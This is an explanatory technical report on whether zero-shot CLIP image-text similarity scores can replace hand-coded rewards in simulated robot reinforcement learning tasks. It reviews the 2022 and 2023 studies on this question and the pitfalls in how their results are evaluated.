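# Zero-shot CLIP rewards against hand-coded rewards in simulated robot tasks

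## How a text-based reward is compared with a hand-coded one

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or other program by trial and error. The program receives a number called the reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. In simulated robot tasks, an engineer usually writes the reward as a formula over the simulator's internal state, such as the distance between the gripper and a block. Since 2022, several research groups have tried replacing the formula with one sentence that describes the finished task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Their reward is a score of how well the current camera image fits that sentence, computed with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

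A text-based reward uses a sentence and a pretrained image-text model in place of an engineer's formula. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, write that hand-coded rewards are expensive to design and often need the true state of the scene, which a robot outside a simulator does not have. The main alternative is to learn a reward from human feedback, but Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write that this is usually expensive too. Some early studies made what this report calls the parity claim, that agents trained on a text-based reward did as well as agents trained on the hand-coded one. *Reward-Zero* (2026) still lists brittle grounding, where the images and the wording do not match, among the open problems of language-derived rewards.

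### What the agent learns from

At each time step the simulated world is in some state $s$: the positions and velocities of everything in the scene. The agent, which is the program controlling the robot, picks an action $a$. The simulator computes the next state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

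$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rocamonde and colleagues set it to 0.95 for their humanoid robot, so a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

Hand-coded rewards are broadly either sparse, given only when the goal condition holds, or dense, also given for partial progress. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a dense reward for a task in which a gripper must reach a hidden target. The reward at each step is $10\max(0, 1 - d/1.2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres, or 20 once the gripper is within 5 centimetres. The reward rises as the gripper gets closer, from 5 per step at 60 centimetres to 9 at 12 centimetres. If the engineer kept only the reward of 20, an agent that never reached the target by chance would have nothing to learn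 from.

### From captions to a reward

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, then raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ wrong ones. The loss measures how well the networks solve a multiple-choice problem in both directions, picking the right text for each image and the right image for each text. Each batch held 32,768 real pairs, which gave more than a billion wrong ones.

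The word "zero-shot" comes from how Radford and colleagues then used CLIP to classify photographs. They embedded the name of each category as text and chose the category whose embedding was closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million ImageNet examples on which that network was trained.

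Rocamonde and colleagues turn the same similarity into a reward. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of the task sentence and $\mathbf{v}_s$ the embedding of the image that the camera renders in state $s$, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}_s|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two embeddings, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the text "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the embedding (1, 2, 2), a frame of the robot standing has (2, 1, 2), and a frame of it kneeling has (2, 3, 6). Their lengths are 3, 3 and 7.

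- Standing: (1·2 + 2·1 + 2·2) / (3·3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89
- Kneeling: (1·2 + 2·3 + 2·6) / (3·7) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

The kneeling frame correctly scores higher, but the robot already collects most of the reward by standing still. Over 100 steps without discounting, standing earns about 89 and kneeling about 95, and the algorithm has to learn to kneel from that difference. If the robot scored 0.96 per step in another pose, such as lying on its side with its knees bent, it would learn that pose instead.

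This use of CLIP also differs from photo classification, in which CLIP compares several sentences with one image. As a reward, it compares hundreds of nearly identical frames of one scene with a single sentence. In CLIP's training, the wrong images for a caption mostly came from unrelated web pages, so training did little to teach it to rank an image of a block 10 centimetres from its goal above one of a block 15 centimetres away. Experiments are needed to show whether CLIP can do this anyway.

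The score is easy to add to training. In the implementation by Rocamonde and colleagues, the program computes the sentence's embedding once and records the simulation in a buffer. At regular intervals, it runs a batch of stored frames through the image encoder and writes the resulting scores in place of the environment's rewards. The rest of the learning algorithm is unchanged.

### The test environments

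The simplest tests are balancing and driving problems from Gymnasium, a library of standard environments. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reward is +1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart runs off the edge, or 500 steps have passed.

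MountainCar puts a weak car in a valley with the goal on top of the right-hand hill. In the continuous-action version, full throttle changes the car's velocity by 0.0015 per step while the slope can reduce it by up to 0.0025, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* gives a reward of +100 at the goal and subtracts 0.1 times the square of the action at every step. The discrete-action version, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, subtracts 1 per step until the car reaches the flag.

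The inverted pendulum is the cart-pole task rebuilt in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A harder version hinges a second pole on top of the first. Gymnasium's *Inverted Double Pendulum* gives the hand-coded reward for this version as +10 for each step in which the second pole is upright, minus $0.01x^2 + (y-2)^2$ for the position of its tip, minus a penalty on velocity.

The manipulation tasks use simulated models of two real robot arms, Sawyer and Fetch. Reaching means bringing the gripper to a point in space, and pushing means sliding an object to where it belongs. Many such tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of 50 that Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built around a single Sawyer arm. Each has its own dense reward, which the designers shaped so that existing algorithms could solve the task. It also has a separate success test. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized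 Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) writes the test as

$$\|o - g\|_2 < \epsilon$$

where $o$ is the position of the object, $g$ the goal position and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. For reaching, the gripper takes the place of the object.

Papers differ on when the success condition must hold. The original Meta-World protocol counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any moment. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) requires it to hold at the last step, on the grounds that this is closer to real deployment. An episode in which the arm pushes the puck across the target and off the far side succeeds under the original rule but fails under the stricter one. Success rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for tasks with the same name.

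### One comparison, step by step

Take pushing a puck to a target. A fair test of parity runs as follows.

1. Fix the environment. Both agents get the same arm, the same range of starting positions and the same episode length, and their policies see the same input, whether that is camera images or the simulator's numbers.
2. Train one agent on the hand-coded reward. This agent is the oracle, because its reward reads the simulator's state directly.
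3. Train a second agent on the CLIP score for a sentence that describes the puck at its target. The learning algorithm, its settings and the number of training steps stay the same.
4. Run both finished policies on the same kind of evaluation episodes and score both with the true reward, meaning the hand-coded reward or success test that serves as the yardstick.
5. Repeat everything with several seeds. A seed fixes the randomness of one training run, and a single lucky or unlucky run can reverse the order of two agents.

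Scoring both agents by the true reward matters because the two training rewards have different units. Also, an agent trained for millions of steps to raise its CLIP score will probably have a high one whether or not the puck is near the target. Mahmoudieh and colleagues follow this pattern, using one algorithm, PPO, for every reward and averaging over three seeds. Rocamonde and colleagues call evaluation by the true reward the most popular method in the literature.

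Ending episodes early can invalidate the comparison. CartPole's own reward is a constant +1 per step, so the agent learns to balance only because the episode ends, and the reward stops, when the pole falls. Any other positive constant would also work, so a CLIP score that hovered around 0.2 regardless of what the pole did would look like a perfect reward. A CartPole result that keeps the early ending is therefore close to worthless as evidence for a text-based reward. Rocamonde and colleagues noticed this and removed the early endings. Their episodes run for a fixed 200 steps, and the environment's own reward penalizes the agent for dropping the pole instead.

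### What the measurements can show

The success rate, the share of evaluation episodes that meet the success condition, is the easiest number to read and comes closest to what a user of the robot cares about. It is also coarse, since two agents can both score 0% even if one brings the puck within a centimetre of the tolerance, or both score 100% even if one takes ten times as long. Some tasks, such as kneeling and other poses, have no formula for success, so Rocamonde and colleagues had one author watch 100 episodes and count those in which the robot held the pose at least half the time. This count can show that CLIP taught the robot to kneel, but not whether it did so as well as a hand-coded reward would, because there was no hand-coded agent to compare it with.

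Return under the true reward reflects partial progress and speed, but very different behavior can produce the same average. Mahmoudieh and colleagues score some of their policies with a reward of 1 for every step in which the objects are in the right place, in episodes of up to 100 steps. An average return of 30 could mean that the robot puts the objects in place late in every episode, or that it does so quickly in a third of them and never in the rest. Return can also penalize the text-based agent for things its prompt doesn't mention. In MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues use the prompt "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". The prompt doesn't mention throttle use, which the continuous version's standard reward penalizes at every step, so an agent could reach the flag every time and still score lower than one trained on the standard reward.

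Sample efficiency measures how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given success rate. It can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same final success rate, which is useful when somebody proposes adding a CLIP score to a hand-coded reward to speed up learning. However, the result depends on the success rate chosen, and an agent that never reaches it has no value to report. Step counts also leave out how much computation each step takes. A distance formula takes almost none, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues spread rendering and CLIP over four graphics cards.

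Measuring how well a text-based reward correlates with the hand-coded one requires no training. The researcher computes both rewards for a set of states and checks whether they rise and fall together. Rocamonde and colleagues use EPIC distance, a refinement of this idea. Such checks are quick enough to run on dozens of sentences describing the task, and a reward that fails badly is probably not worth training on. However, the result depends on which states are in the set, and a learning agent will reach others. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) run a related check. They rank stored frames by similarity to a goal and count how many of the top frames satisfy it. They also train policies from stored data, using the similarity in place of the reward, and these beat policies that merely imitate the data. This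 is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than matching an agent trained on the hand-coded reward would be.

### Three different rewards called zero-shot

Rocamonde and colleagues use the plain CLIP score, which is the cosine formula above with the encoders as their developers released them. They sometimes add goal-baseline regularization, a correction that uses a second sentence describing the neutral scene ("a humanoid robot") to remove irrelevant image content. The method is still zero-shot because the correction requires no images or labels from the task.

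Mahmoudieh and colleagues also use "zero-shot" for a fine-tuned CLIP reward. They find that the plain CLIP score, which they call their base model, cannot handle spatial relations such as one block being to the right of another. For their full model, they therefore fine-tune CLIP on images from the robot environment with automatically generated captions. The reward is 1 if the current image fits the goal sentence better than it fits several wrong sentences, and 0 otherwise. Their use of "zero-shot" is fair in that nobody supplied demonstrations, goal images or rewards from the environment. Rocamonde and colleagues reserve the term for CLIP without any fine-tuning and describe the extra training data as "a carefully crafted dataset". This report uses their narrower definition, so it does not count the full model as zero-shot and treats its results as little evidence of what CLIP can do without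 fine-tuning.

A video-text similarity score comes from a different kind of model, which compares a sentence with a whole clip of the robot moving. Unlike a single frame, a clip can show whether a door is opening or closing. But if the score arrives only at the end of the episode, the agent has to work out which of its many actions earned it. Results with such a score are evidence about video models and late rewards as much as about describing a task in words, and they do not carry over to a CLIP score given at every step.

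## The first claim of parity: pushing, stacking and placing blocks (2022)

Rocamonde and colleagues credit a 2022 study by Mahmoudieh and colleagues with the first successful use of CLIP as a language-conditioned reward for robot arms. Mahmoudieh and colleagues say their method needs only a goal sentence and camera images, and never uses the simulator's state. On three tasks with blocks and pucks, agents trained this way did as well as agents whose reward was calculated from the objects' true positions. In their conference talk, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell summarized the result on a slide as "Same performance as Oracle Reward".

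Several earlier methods used goal images, which also avoid the need for the simulator's state, but a goal image shows only one particular scene. Mahmoudieh and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. If the goal image shows a red chair and yellow flowers, the robot may steer away from a blue chair next to red flowers, which fits the description equally well. The user would need many images to cover such variation. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, used 10,000 examples of success to teach a simulated arm to push a cylinder to one spot. A sentence takes seconds to write, but earlier methods that accepted sentences still needed the true state or demonstrations to compute the reward.

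### Why the plain CLIP score fails on spatial goals

Mahmoudieh and colleagues first tried the plain CLIP score, plotting it over two series of images. In the first, a pendulum swings upright, and the score rose as the pendulum approached upright from either side. In the second, a blue object moves towards a yellow one, and the sentence asks for the two to be close together. The score rose as the gap shrank but dipped at the closest image, where it should have peaked, so an agent maximizing it would do best to stop short of the goal. When they trained agents on the plain score, using prompts such as "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block", the agents failed at pushing, stacking and placing.

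Tests without a robot point to the same weakness in CLIP, which could tell what was in a scene but not how the objects were arranged. *ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested six versions of CLIP on generated images of colored spheres, cubes and cylinders, much like a block-stacking scene. In one test, CLIP had to match a sentence such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" to the right one of two images. The six versions scored between 49% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. When the images differed in which objects were present, they scored between 94% and 97%.

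Newer encoders have the same problem. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten encoders, including the ResNet-50 version of CLIP that Mahmoudieh and colleagues used, and all ten were near chance at telling left from right. Even after a search through a million captions for better wording, nine of the ten were still near chance on photographs of two objects, while the other reached a median of 68%. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "left" and "right" are harder for image-text models than "on" and "under", and links this to training captions, whose writers tend to prefer phrases like "next to". Placing a block to the right of another should therefore be harder for CLIP than stacking it, although the plain score failed at both.

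Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also traced the loss of position information to the pooling step. An image encoder computes a grid of features, with one set of numbers for each region of the image, then pools the grid into a single embedding. They pasted two objects onto a plain background and varied only the arrangement. For nine of the ten encoders, the pooled embedding did not reveal which object was on which side. A simple classifier using the grid could identify the correct arrangement out of four 81% to 99% of the time. The CLIP score uses only the pooled embedding, so a method that goes back to the grid has a good chance of recovering the positions.

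### From object names to a reward of 0 or 1

Mahmoudieh and colleagues return to the grid. They use CLIP to find the objects and written rules to describe their arrangement, then train a new model on the descriptions.

The program starts by collecting images with the arm and the objects in random positions, while the arm takes random actions. It also needs a list of the noun phrases that users will put in their sentences, such as "red block" and "yellow block". For each phrase, it locates the object with Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image contributed most to a network's output. Let $y$ be the similarity between the image and the phrase "yellow block". Let $A^k$ be one of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, a small grid whose values are high wherever some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight and adds the maps up:

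$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions in the grid. A map gets a large weight if increasing its values would increase the similarity to "yellow block", so the heatmap $H$ is highest where patterns typical of a yellow block occur. The program takes the highest point as the block's pixel coordinates. Mahmoudieh and colleagues also tried Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, but without further training it did not detect the blocks as objects.

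Next, nine written rules turn the coordinates into a caption. With $x$ running to the right and $y$ running upwards in the front camera's image, the caption "object 1 on the right of object 2" requires only $x_1 > x_2$. "Object 1 on top of object 2" requires

$$|x_1 - x_2| < \epsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_2 < y_1 < y_2 + \epsilon_2$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are thresholds. "In front of" and "behind" need a second camera at the side. "Close to" requires the distance between the objects to be below a threshold in the image from a camera tilted 45 degrees downwards, and "inside of" is the same rule with a much smaller threshold. The remaining rules cover "on the left of", "below" and "in between".

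Suppose Grad-CAM puts the yellow block at (102, 70) and the red block at (100, 50), and the thresholds are 10 and 30 pixels. The yellow block is 2 pixels to the right of the red block and 20 pixels higher, so the caption is "yellow block on top of red block". The rules as written overlap, because these positions also satisfy "on the right of".

Mahmoudieh and colleagues then train a CLIP-style model on the captioned images, using the same kind of loss as the original CLIP. They write that they started from CLIP's pretrained encoders, but also that training "from scratch" on the new data worked well, so it is unclear how much of the original CLIP remains in the model. Either way, the model's spatial knowledge comes from the rules.

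This training works, which is a little surprising because Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fine-tuned encoders on 256,000 image-caption pairs and found that the ordinary similarity score still did not distinguish left from right. The robot's reward model probably does better because it only has to handle a few colored objects in one simulated scene.

During reinforcement learning, this model supplies the reward. The agent gets 1 if the goal sentence scores higher than every wrong sentence, and 0 otherwise. For example, it gets 1 if the goal "yellow block on top of red block" scores 0.31 and the best wrong sentence scores 0.28. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that a 0-or-1 reward worked better than the raw similarity, and comparing sentences meant they didn't have to choose a cutoff by hand.

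### The three manipulation tasks

In the pushing task, a Sawyer arm has to push a blue puck close to a yellow one. In the other two, a Fetch arm has to stack a yellow block on a red block or place it to the right of the red block. All three tasks use a planar setup, which makes them simpler than free movement in three dimensions. With three seeds per task, the study cannot detect small differences. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used PPO throughout and compared the full model with four other rewards:

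- The oracle gives 1 for every step in which the objects' true positions satisfy the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a classifier trained on images of the finished task. Here it also outputs 1 or 0.
- The plain CLIP score leaves out the spatial training.
- Curiosity rewards the agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. It has no information about the goal.

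The full model performed as well as the oracle and VICE on all three tasks. The plain CLIP score failed on all three with the same learning algorithm, so the spatial training must account for the improvement. The curiosity agent did not learn to stack or place, so exploration alone does not solve those tasks. Pushing is weaker evidence because the curiosity agent did learn to bring the pucks together, though it later began to separate them again.

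The version of VICE in this comparison lacks an important part of the original, so matching it means less than it seems to. Fu and colleagues retrained the classifier throughout learning, using states the current agent reached as negative examples, and used a graded reward. On their pushing task, this method left the cylinder an average of 0.09 from its target, compared with 0.17 for an agent trained on the true 0-or-1 reward. The method performed about as well as a dense hand-coded reward based on the distances between arm, cylinder and target. A classifier trained only once, before learning began, failed with a distance of 0.25.

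Mahmoudieh and colleagues describe the negative examples only as images that do not show the goal, and they reduce the output to 0 or 1. All three of their successful agents therefore learned from binary rewards. The comparison includes no dense reward for any of the manipulation tasks, and the sparse oracle is easier to match than a well-designed dense reward would have been.

### The double pendulum

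On the inverted double pendulum, the agent trained on the plain CLIP score did slightly better, on average over three seeds, than the agent trained on the oracle, which here is the environment's own dense reward. This is the only result in the study that supports parity in the narrow sense for a zero-shot reward.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues write that the plain score came out ahead "by chance", and they do not claim that CLIP is the better reward. They also speculate that the oracle was at a disadvantage because its designers had intended it for agents that read the simulator's state, whereas these agents learned from images. More seeds would probably remove the gap if it was due to chance. If the oracle was poorly suited to image input, the gap would remain, but it would reflect the oracle's weakness more than CLIP's strength.

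Ending episodes early may also have helped. The standard version of this environment ends the episode when the poles fall, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues do not say that they changed this. If they kept it, any reward that stayed positive would have trained the agent to keep the poles up, as in CartPole. The plain score rises as a pendulum approaches upright, so it may have contributed too. A control agent with a constant reward of 1 would have shown how much the score contributed.

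### One policy for many sentences

Training a new agent for every sentence is slow, so Mahmoudieh and colleagues also built a single policy that takes the sentence as input. They chose three relations (left of, right of and on top of) and blocks in three colors, which gives 18 tasks because the order of the two blocks matters. They trained one agent per task for 200,000 steps with the full reward model and recorded 50 episodes from each. They then trained the single policy to imitate these recordings, given the image and CLIP's embedding of the sentence.

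The test tasks included a blue block, which had not appeared in any of the policy's training images or sentences. Pairing it with each of the three other colors gave 18 new tasks. One comparison policy received a task number instead of the sentence. On new tasks, it used the number of the training task with the most similar wording. For "a blue block on the right of a yellow block", that could be the number for "a red block on the right of a yellow block". Another comparison policy received only the image.

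The scores are average returns under the oracle reward, which gives at most one point for each of 100 steps. The blocks never start in the correct arrangement. In the last two columns, the starting positions vary twice as much as in training.

| Input besides the image | Training tasks | New tasks | Training tasks, wider starts | New tasks, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sentence | 29.89 | 22.41 | 21.14 | 15.69 |
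| Task number | 26.71 | 17.20 | 17.03 | 11.74 |
| Nothing | 17.91 | 14.82 | 14.81 | 10.79 |

The standard errors are all around 1, so the advantage of the policy given a sentence on new tasks is unlikely to be noise. That policy kept about three quarters of its score when a block had an unfamiliar color. But the policy given no instructions still scored 14.82 on the new tasks, about two thirds as much as the policy given a sentence. It had learned to move blocks to plausible places, and some of these happened to be correct.

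These numbers support using language to instruct a robot, but they are not evidence of parity, because the table doesn't include a policy built from agents trained on the oracle reward. Such a policy might have scored 30 or 60 on the training tasks. The scores on new tasks also depend on how well the network imitates and how well CLIP's text encoder relates new sentences to familiar ones. The reward model was not used to choose actions for the blue block.

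### How much a person still has to supply

Rocamonde and colleagues describe this way of getting a reward from CLIP as complex and ad hoc. They object mainly to the fine-tuning, which they consider less practical and less sample-efficient than using CLIP as released. The best reply is that nobody had to label images, because the program generated both the images and their captions. Mahmoudieh and colleagues also say they used the simplest spatial descriptions they could think of and did not tune them.

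This addresses the complaint about labeling effort, but a person still has to supply the list of nouns, the nine rules, their thresholds, the camera positions and the wrong sentences. The training images also have to include the relevant arrangements. If no image shows one block on top of another, no caption will include "on top of" and the model cannot learn the phrase. A simulator can place blocks in random positions automatically, but on a real table someone would have to arrange them, or the robot would have to do so by accident.

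Subramanian and colleagues, who also include Darrell, used a similar approach to find the object in a photograph that a phrase refers to. CLIP scores each object separately, and written rules handle the relations between objects. For "left", the rule checks whether the center of one object's box is to the left of the center of the other's. In both studies, the written rules supply spatial information that the CLIP score lacked.

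### The same rules on estimated and true positions

The caption rules closely resemble the oracle's rules. For the three manipulation tasks, they compare as follows.

| Task | Caption rule, applied to positions estimated from images | Oracle rule, applied to true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Distance between the pucks is below a threshold | Distance between the pucks' centers is below a threshold |
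| Stacking | Yellow block is above the red one, within a horizontal and a vertical threshold | Yellow block is within a horizontal and a vertical threshold distance of the red one |
| Placing | Yellow block is further to the right in the image than the red one | Yellow block is correctly placed on the right of the red one |

Both rewards are also either 0 or 1. If the trained model classifies the images accurately, the two agents receive the same reward at almost every step, and the same algorithm should learn about equally well from both. Parity in this study therefore means that a model can reproduce a simple position check from pixels well enough for PPO to learn from it. That is useful outside a simulator, where the oracle's check cannot run, but the study did not test a real robot.

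An engineer still decided how close counts as "close" and how far off-center a stacked block may be, but wrote these decisions into the caption generator instead of the reward. The claimed parity therefore does not mean that a sentence can replace the engineer's formula. The caption rules are reusable. The rule for "on top of" works for any two objects that CLIP can find, and three rules were enough for all 18 training tasks. An oracle is reusable in the same way, since a check on true positions also works for any pair of blocks.

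The paper does not test an agent whose reward comes from applying the caption rules directly to the Grad-CAM positions at every step, without a CLIP-style model. This comparison would have helped to show what the language model contributes. If that agent had done equally well, the additional training would have been unnecessary for these tasks. If it had done worse, the trained model would probably have been smoothing out errors in the estimated positions, which are rough because Grad-CAM's grid is much coarser than the image.

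The rules also limit which goals the method can handle. In their talk, Mahmoudieh and colleagues say it does not yet handle poses or goals such as a closed door. Each rule treats an object as a single point, and a single point does not show whether a door is shut or a robot is kneeling. For goals like these, the reward has to come from CLIP's score for the image or from new rules.

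## The case for parity in classic control, and its conditions

Mahmoudieh and colleagues wrote caption rules because the plain CLIP score failed at pushing, stacking and placing. Rocamonde and colleagues argue that the plain score is enough if the CLIP model is large and the rendered scene looks realistic. They train only the policy, and the user supplies one sentence per task. On CartPole, and on MountainCar with added textures, their agents reached a 100% success rate. No agent trained on a hand-coded reward could beat that, so these results support parity on final success rate even without such an agent in the comparison.

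The plain score's earlier failure with blocks may be partly due to the small model that Mahmoudieh and colleagues used, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP (RN50). When Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, RN50 and two larger models failed completely, but the largest model succeeded in every rated episode.

### Goal-baseline regularization

A CLIP embedding encodes a lot about a frame that is irrelevant to the task, such as the background color or the drawing style. As the robot moves, this content can change the score more than progress on the task does. Goal-baseline regularization reduces its influence with a baseline sentence that describes the neutral scene. Rocamonde and colleagues used the first prompts they tried. For CartPole, the goal sentence was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline was "pole and cart". For MountainCar, the goal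 was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline was "a car in the mountain".

Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and let $\text{proj}_L \mathbf{v}$ be the point on that line closest to $\mathbf{v}$. The reward is

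$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L \mathbf{v} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

where $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$ the projection disappears and the formula reduces to $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, the plain CLIP score. At $\alpha = 1$ only the projection counts, so the reward ignores every difference between the image and the goal that is perpendicular to the line.

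Splitting the distance into a part along the line and a part away from it shows what happens in between. Let $t$ be the position of the projection, with $t = 0$ at the baseline and $t = 1$ at the goal, and let $d$ be the distance from the image embedding to the line. By Pythagoras, the formula becomes

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\Big[(1-t)^2\,\|\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 d^2\Big], \qquad t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\|^2}$$

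The position $t$ depends on how much better the image fits the goal sentence than the baseline sentence. The distance $d$ contains everything else, and $\alpha$ reduces its weight. At $\alpha = 0.5$, $d^2$ has a quarter of the weight it has in the plain score.

Suppose the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so $\|\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\|^2 = 0.2$. A frame of the car near the flag has $t = 0.8$ and $d^2 = 1.50$, while a frame of the car in the valley has $t = 0.2$ and $d^2 = 1.36$.

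| $\alpha$ | Car near the flag | Car in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.936 |

With the plain score, the car would earn more by staying in the valley, because the frame near the flag happens to contain more irrelevant content. The correction gives the frame near the flag the higher score. It can also do harm, because the difference between two short sentences may miss something that matters for the task, and $\alpha = 1$ discards whatever it misses. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune, and report that most intermediate values work better than 0 or 1. Judging which value worked requires either a true reward or a person watching the robot.

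### Training and results

Rocamonde and colleagues used standard training algorithms. For CartPole, where the only actions are pushing left and pushing right, they used DQN, which estimates the return that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. For the continuous version of MountainCar, they used SAC, which learns a policy over continuous actions and gives it a bonus for staying somewhat random so that it keeps exploring. Each agent trained for 3 million steps, or 15,000 episodes of 200 steps on CartPole. The discount factor for MountainCar was 0.9999, so a reward 200 steps away kept 98% of its value. This helps because the car first has to drive away from the flag to build up speed.

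In this earlier work, CLIP replaced only the reward. The policies still read the simulator's state, according to *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026). If so, the CartPole agent would receive the position, angle and velocities as four numbers and would not have to learn to extract them from images. The agents of Mahmoudieh and colleagues had to learn from camera images, which is harder.

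On CartPole and textured MountainCar, the success rate was 100% for most values of $\alpha$. On standard MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent. The only difference between the two versions of MountainCar is the textures on the car and the mountain, which are meant to make the image resemble the goal sentence more closely.

The reward curves help explain the difference. For CartPole, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the pole's angle, and it peaked when the pole was upright, whatever the value of $\alpha$. For MountainCar, they plotted it against the car's horizontal position. In the standard version, the peak was roughly at the flag, but the rest of the curve was badly shaped. With textures and regularization, the curve became smooth, and at high values of $\alpha$ it resembled the hill.

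The reward therefore needed more than a peak in the right place. The car starts in the valley and learns from the rewards it collects there, long before it first reaches the flag. A reward that tracks the height of the hill guides it from the start. If the reward also rises along the left-hand slope, the car earns something for backing up that slope, which it has to do to gain speed. The standard hand-coded reward for the continuous version gives no such guidance, because it gives a positive reward only at the flag and otherwise just penalizes throttle.

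The realism condition may be easier to meet outside simulation, where a camera produces realistic images without anyone having to draw textures. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP works better on realistic images because they are closer to its training data. The MountainCar result fits this conjecture, but new textures also change the colors and contrast, and a single pair of renderings is not enough to separate these effects from that of realism.

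The strength of the case for parity also depends on what was measured. Rocamonde and colleagues trained no agent on the hand-coded reward for either task, and they do not report the number of seeds or the size of the CLIP model for these experiments. A final success rate of 100% does not show whether the CLIP agents needed ten times as many steps as agents trained on the hand-coded reward would have, or whether the car wasted throttle on its way up.

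### What early endings give away

Rocamonde and colleagues ran CartPole at a fixed length instead of ending episodes when the pole fell. To show why, the table compares a policy that balances the pole for all 200 steps with one that drops it after 20. It gives their undiscounted returns under four made-up rewards, with and without the early ending.

| Reward per step | Early ending: balances | Early ending: drops | Fixed length: balances | Fixed length: drops |
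|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 always | 40 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.28 upright, 0.24 fallen | 56 | 5.6 | 56 | 48.8 |
| 0.24 upright, 0.28 fallen | 48 | 4.8 | 48 | 55.2 |
| −0.2 always | −40 | −4 | −40 | −40 |

When an episode ends early because the pole has fallen, all three positive rewards favor balancing. Even the reward that scores a fallen pole higher than an upright one would train the agent to balance, because the episode ends before the agent can collect the higher score. When every episode runs for 200 steps, only a reward that scores an upright pole above a fallen one trains the agent to balance. The constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, and the backwards reward trains it to drop the pole.

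The last row shows that ending episodes early can also favor failure. If every step has a reward of −0.2, the best policy is to drop the pole immediately. When episodes have a fixed length, subtracting 0.4 from every reward lowers all returns equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. CLIP scores have no natural zero point, so a result that depends on where zero lies is little evidence about CLIP.

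In MountainCar the problem is reversed, because the standard episode ends when the car succeeds. Suppose the CLIP score is 0.24 in the valley and 0.28 at the flag. A car that reaches the flag after 100 steps collects 24, while a car that stays in the valley for 200 steps collects 48, so the early ending would give the successful car less reward. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending and made the goal an absorbing state, meaning that a car that arrives stays there for the rest of the episode. The successful car then collects 24 + 28 = 52, which is more than 48.

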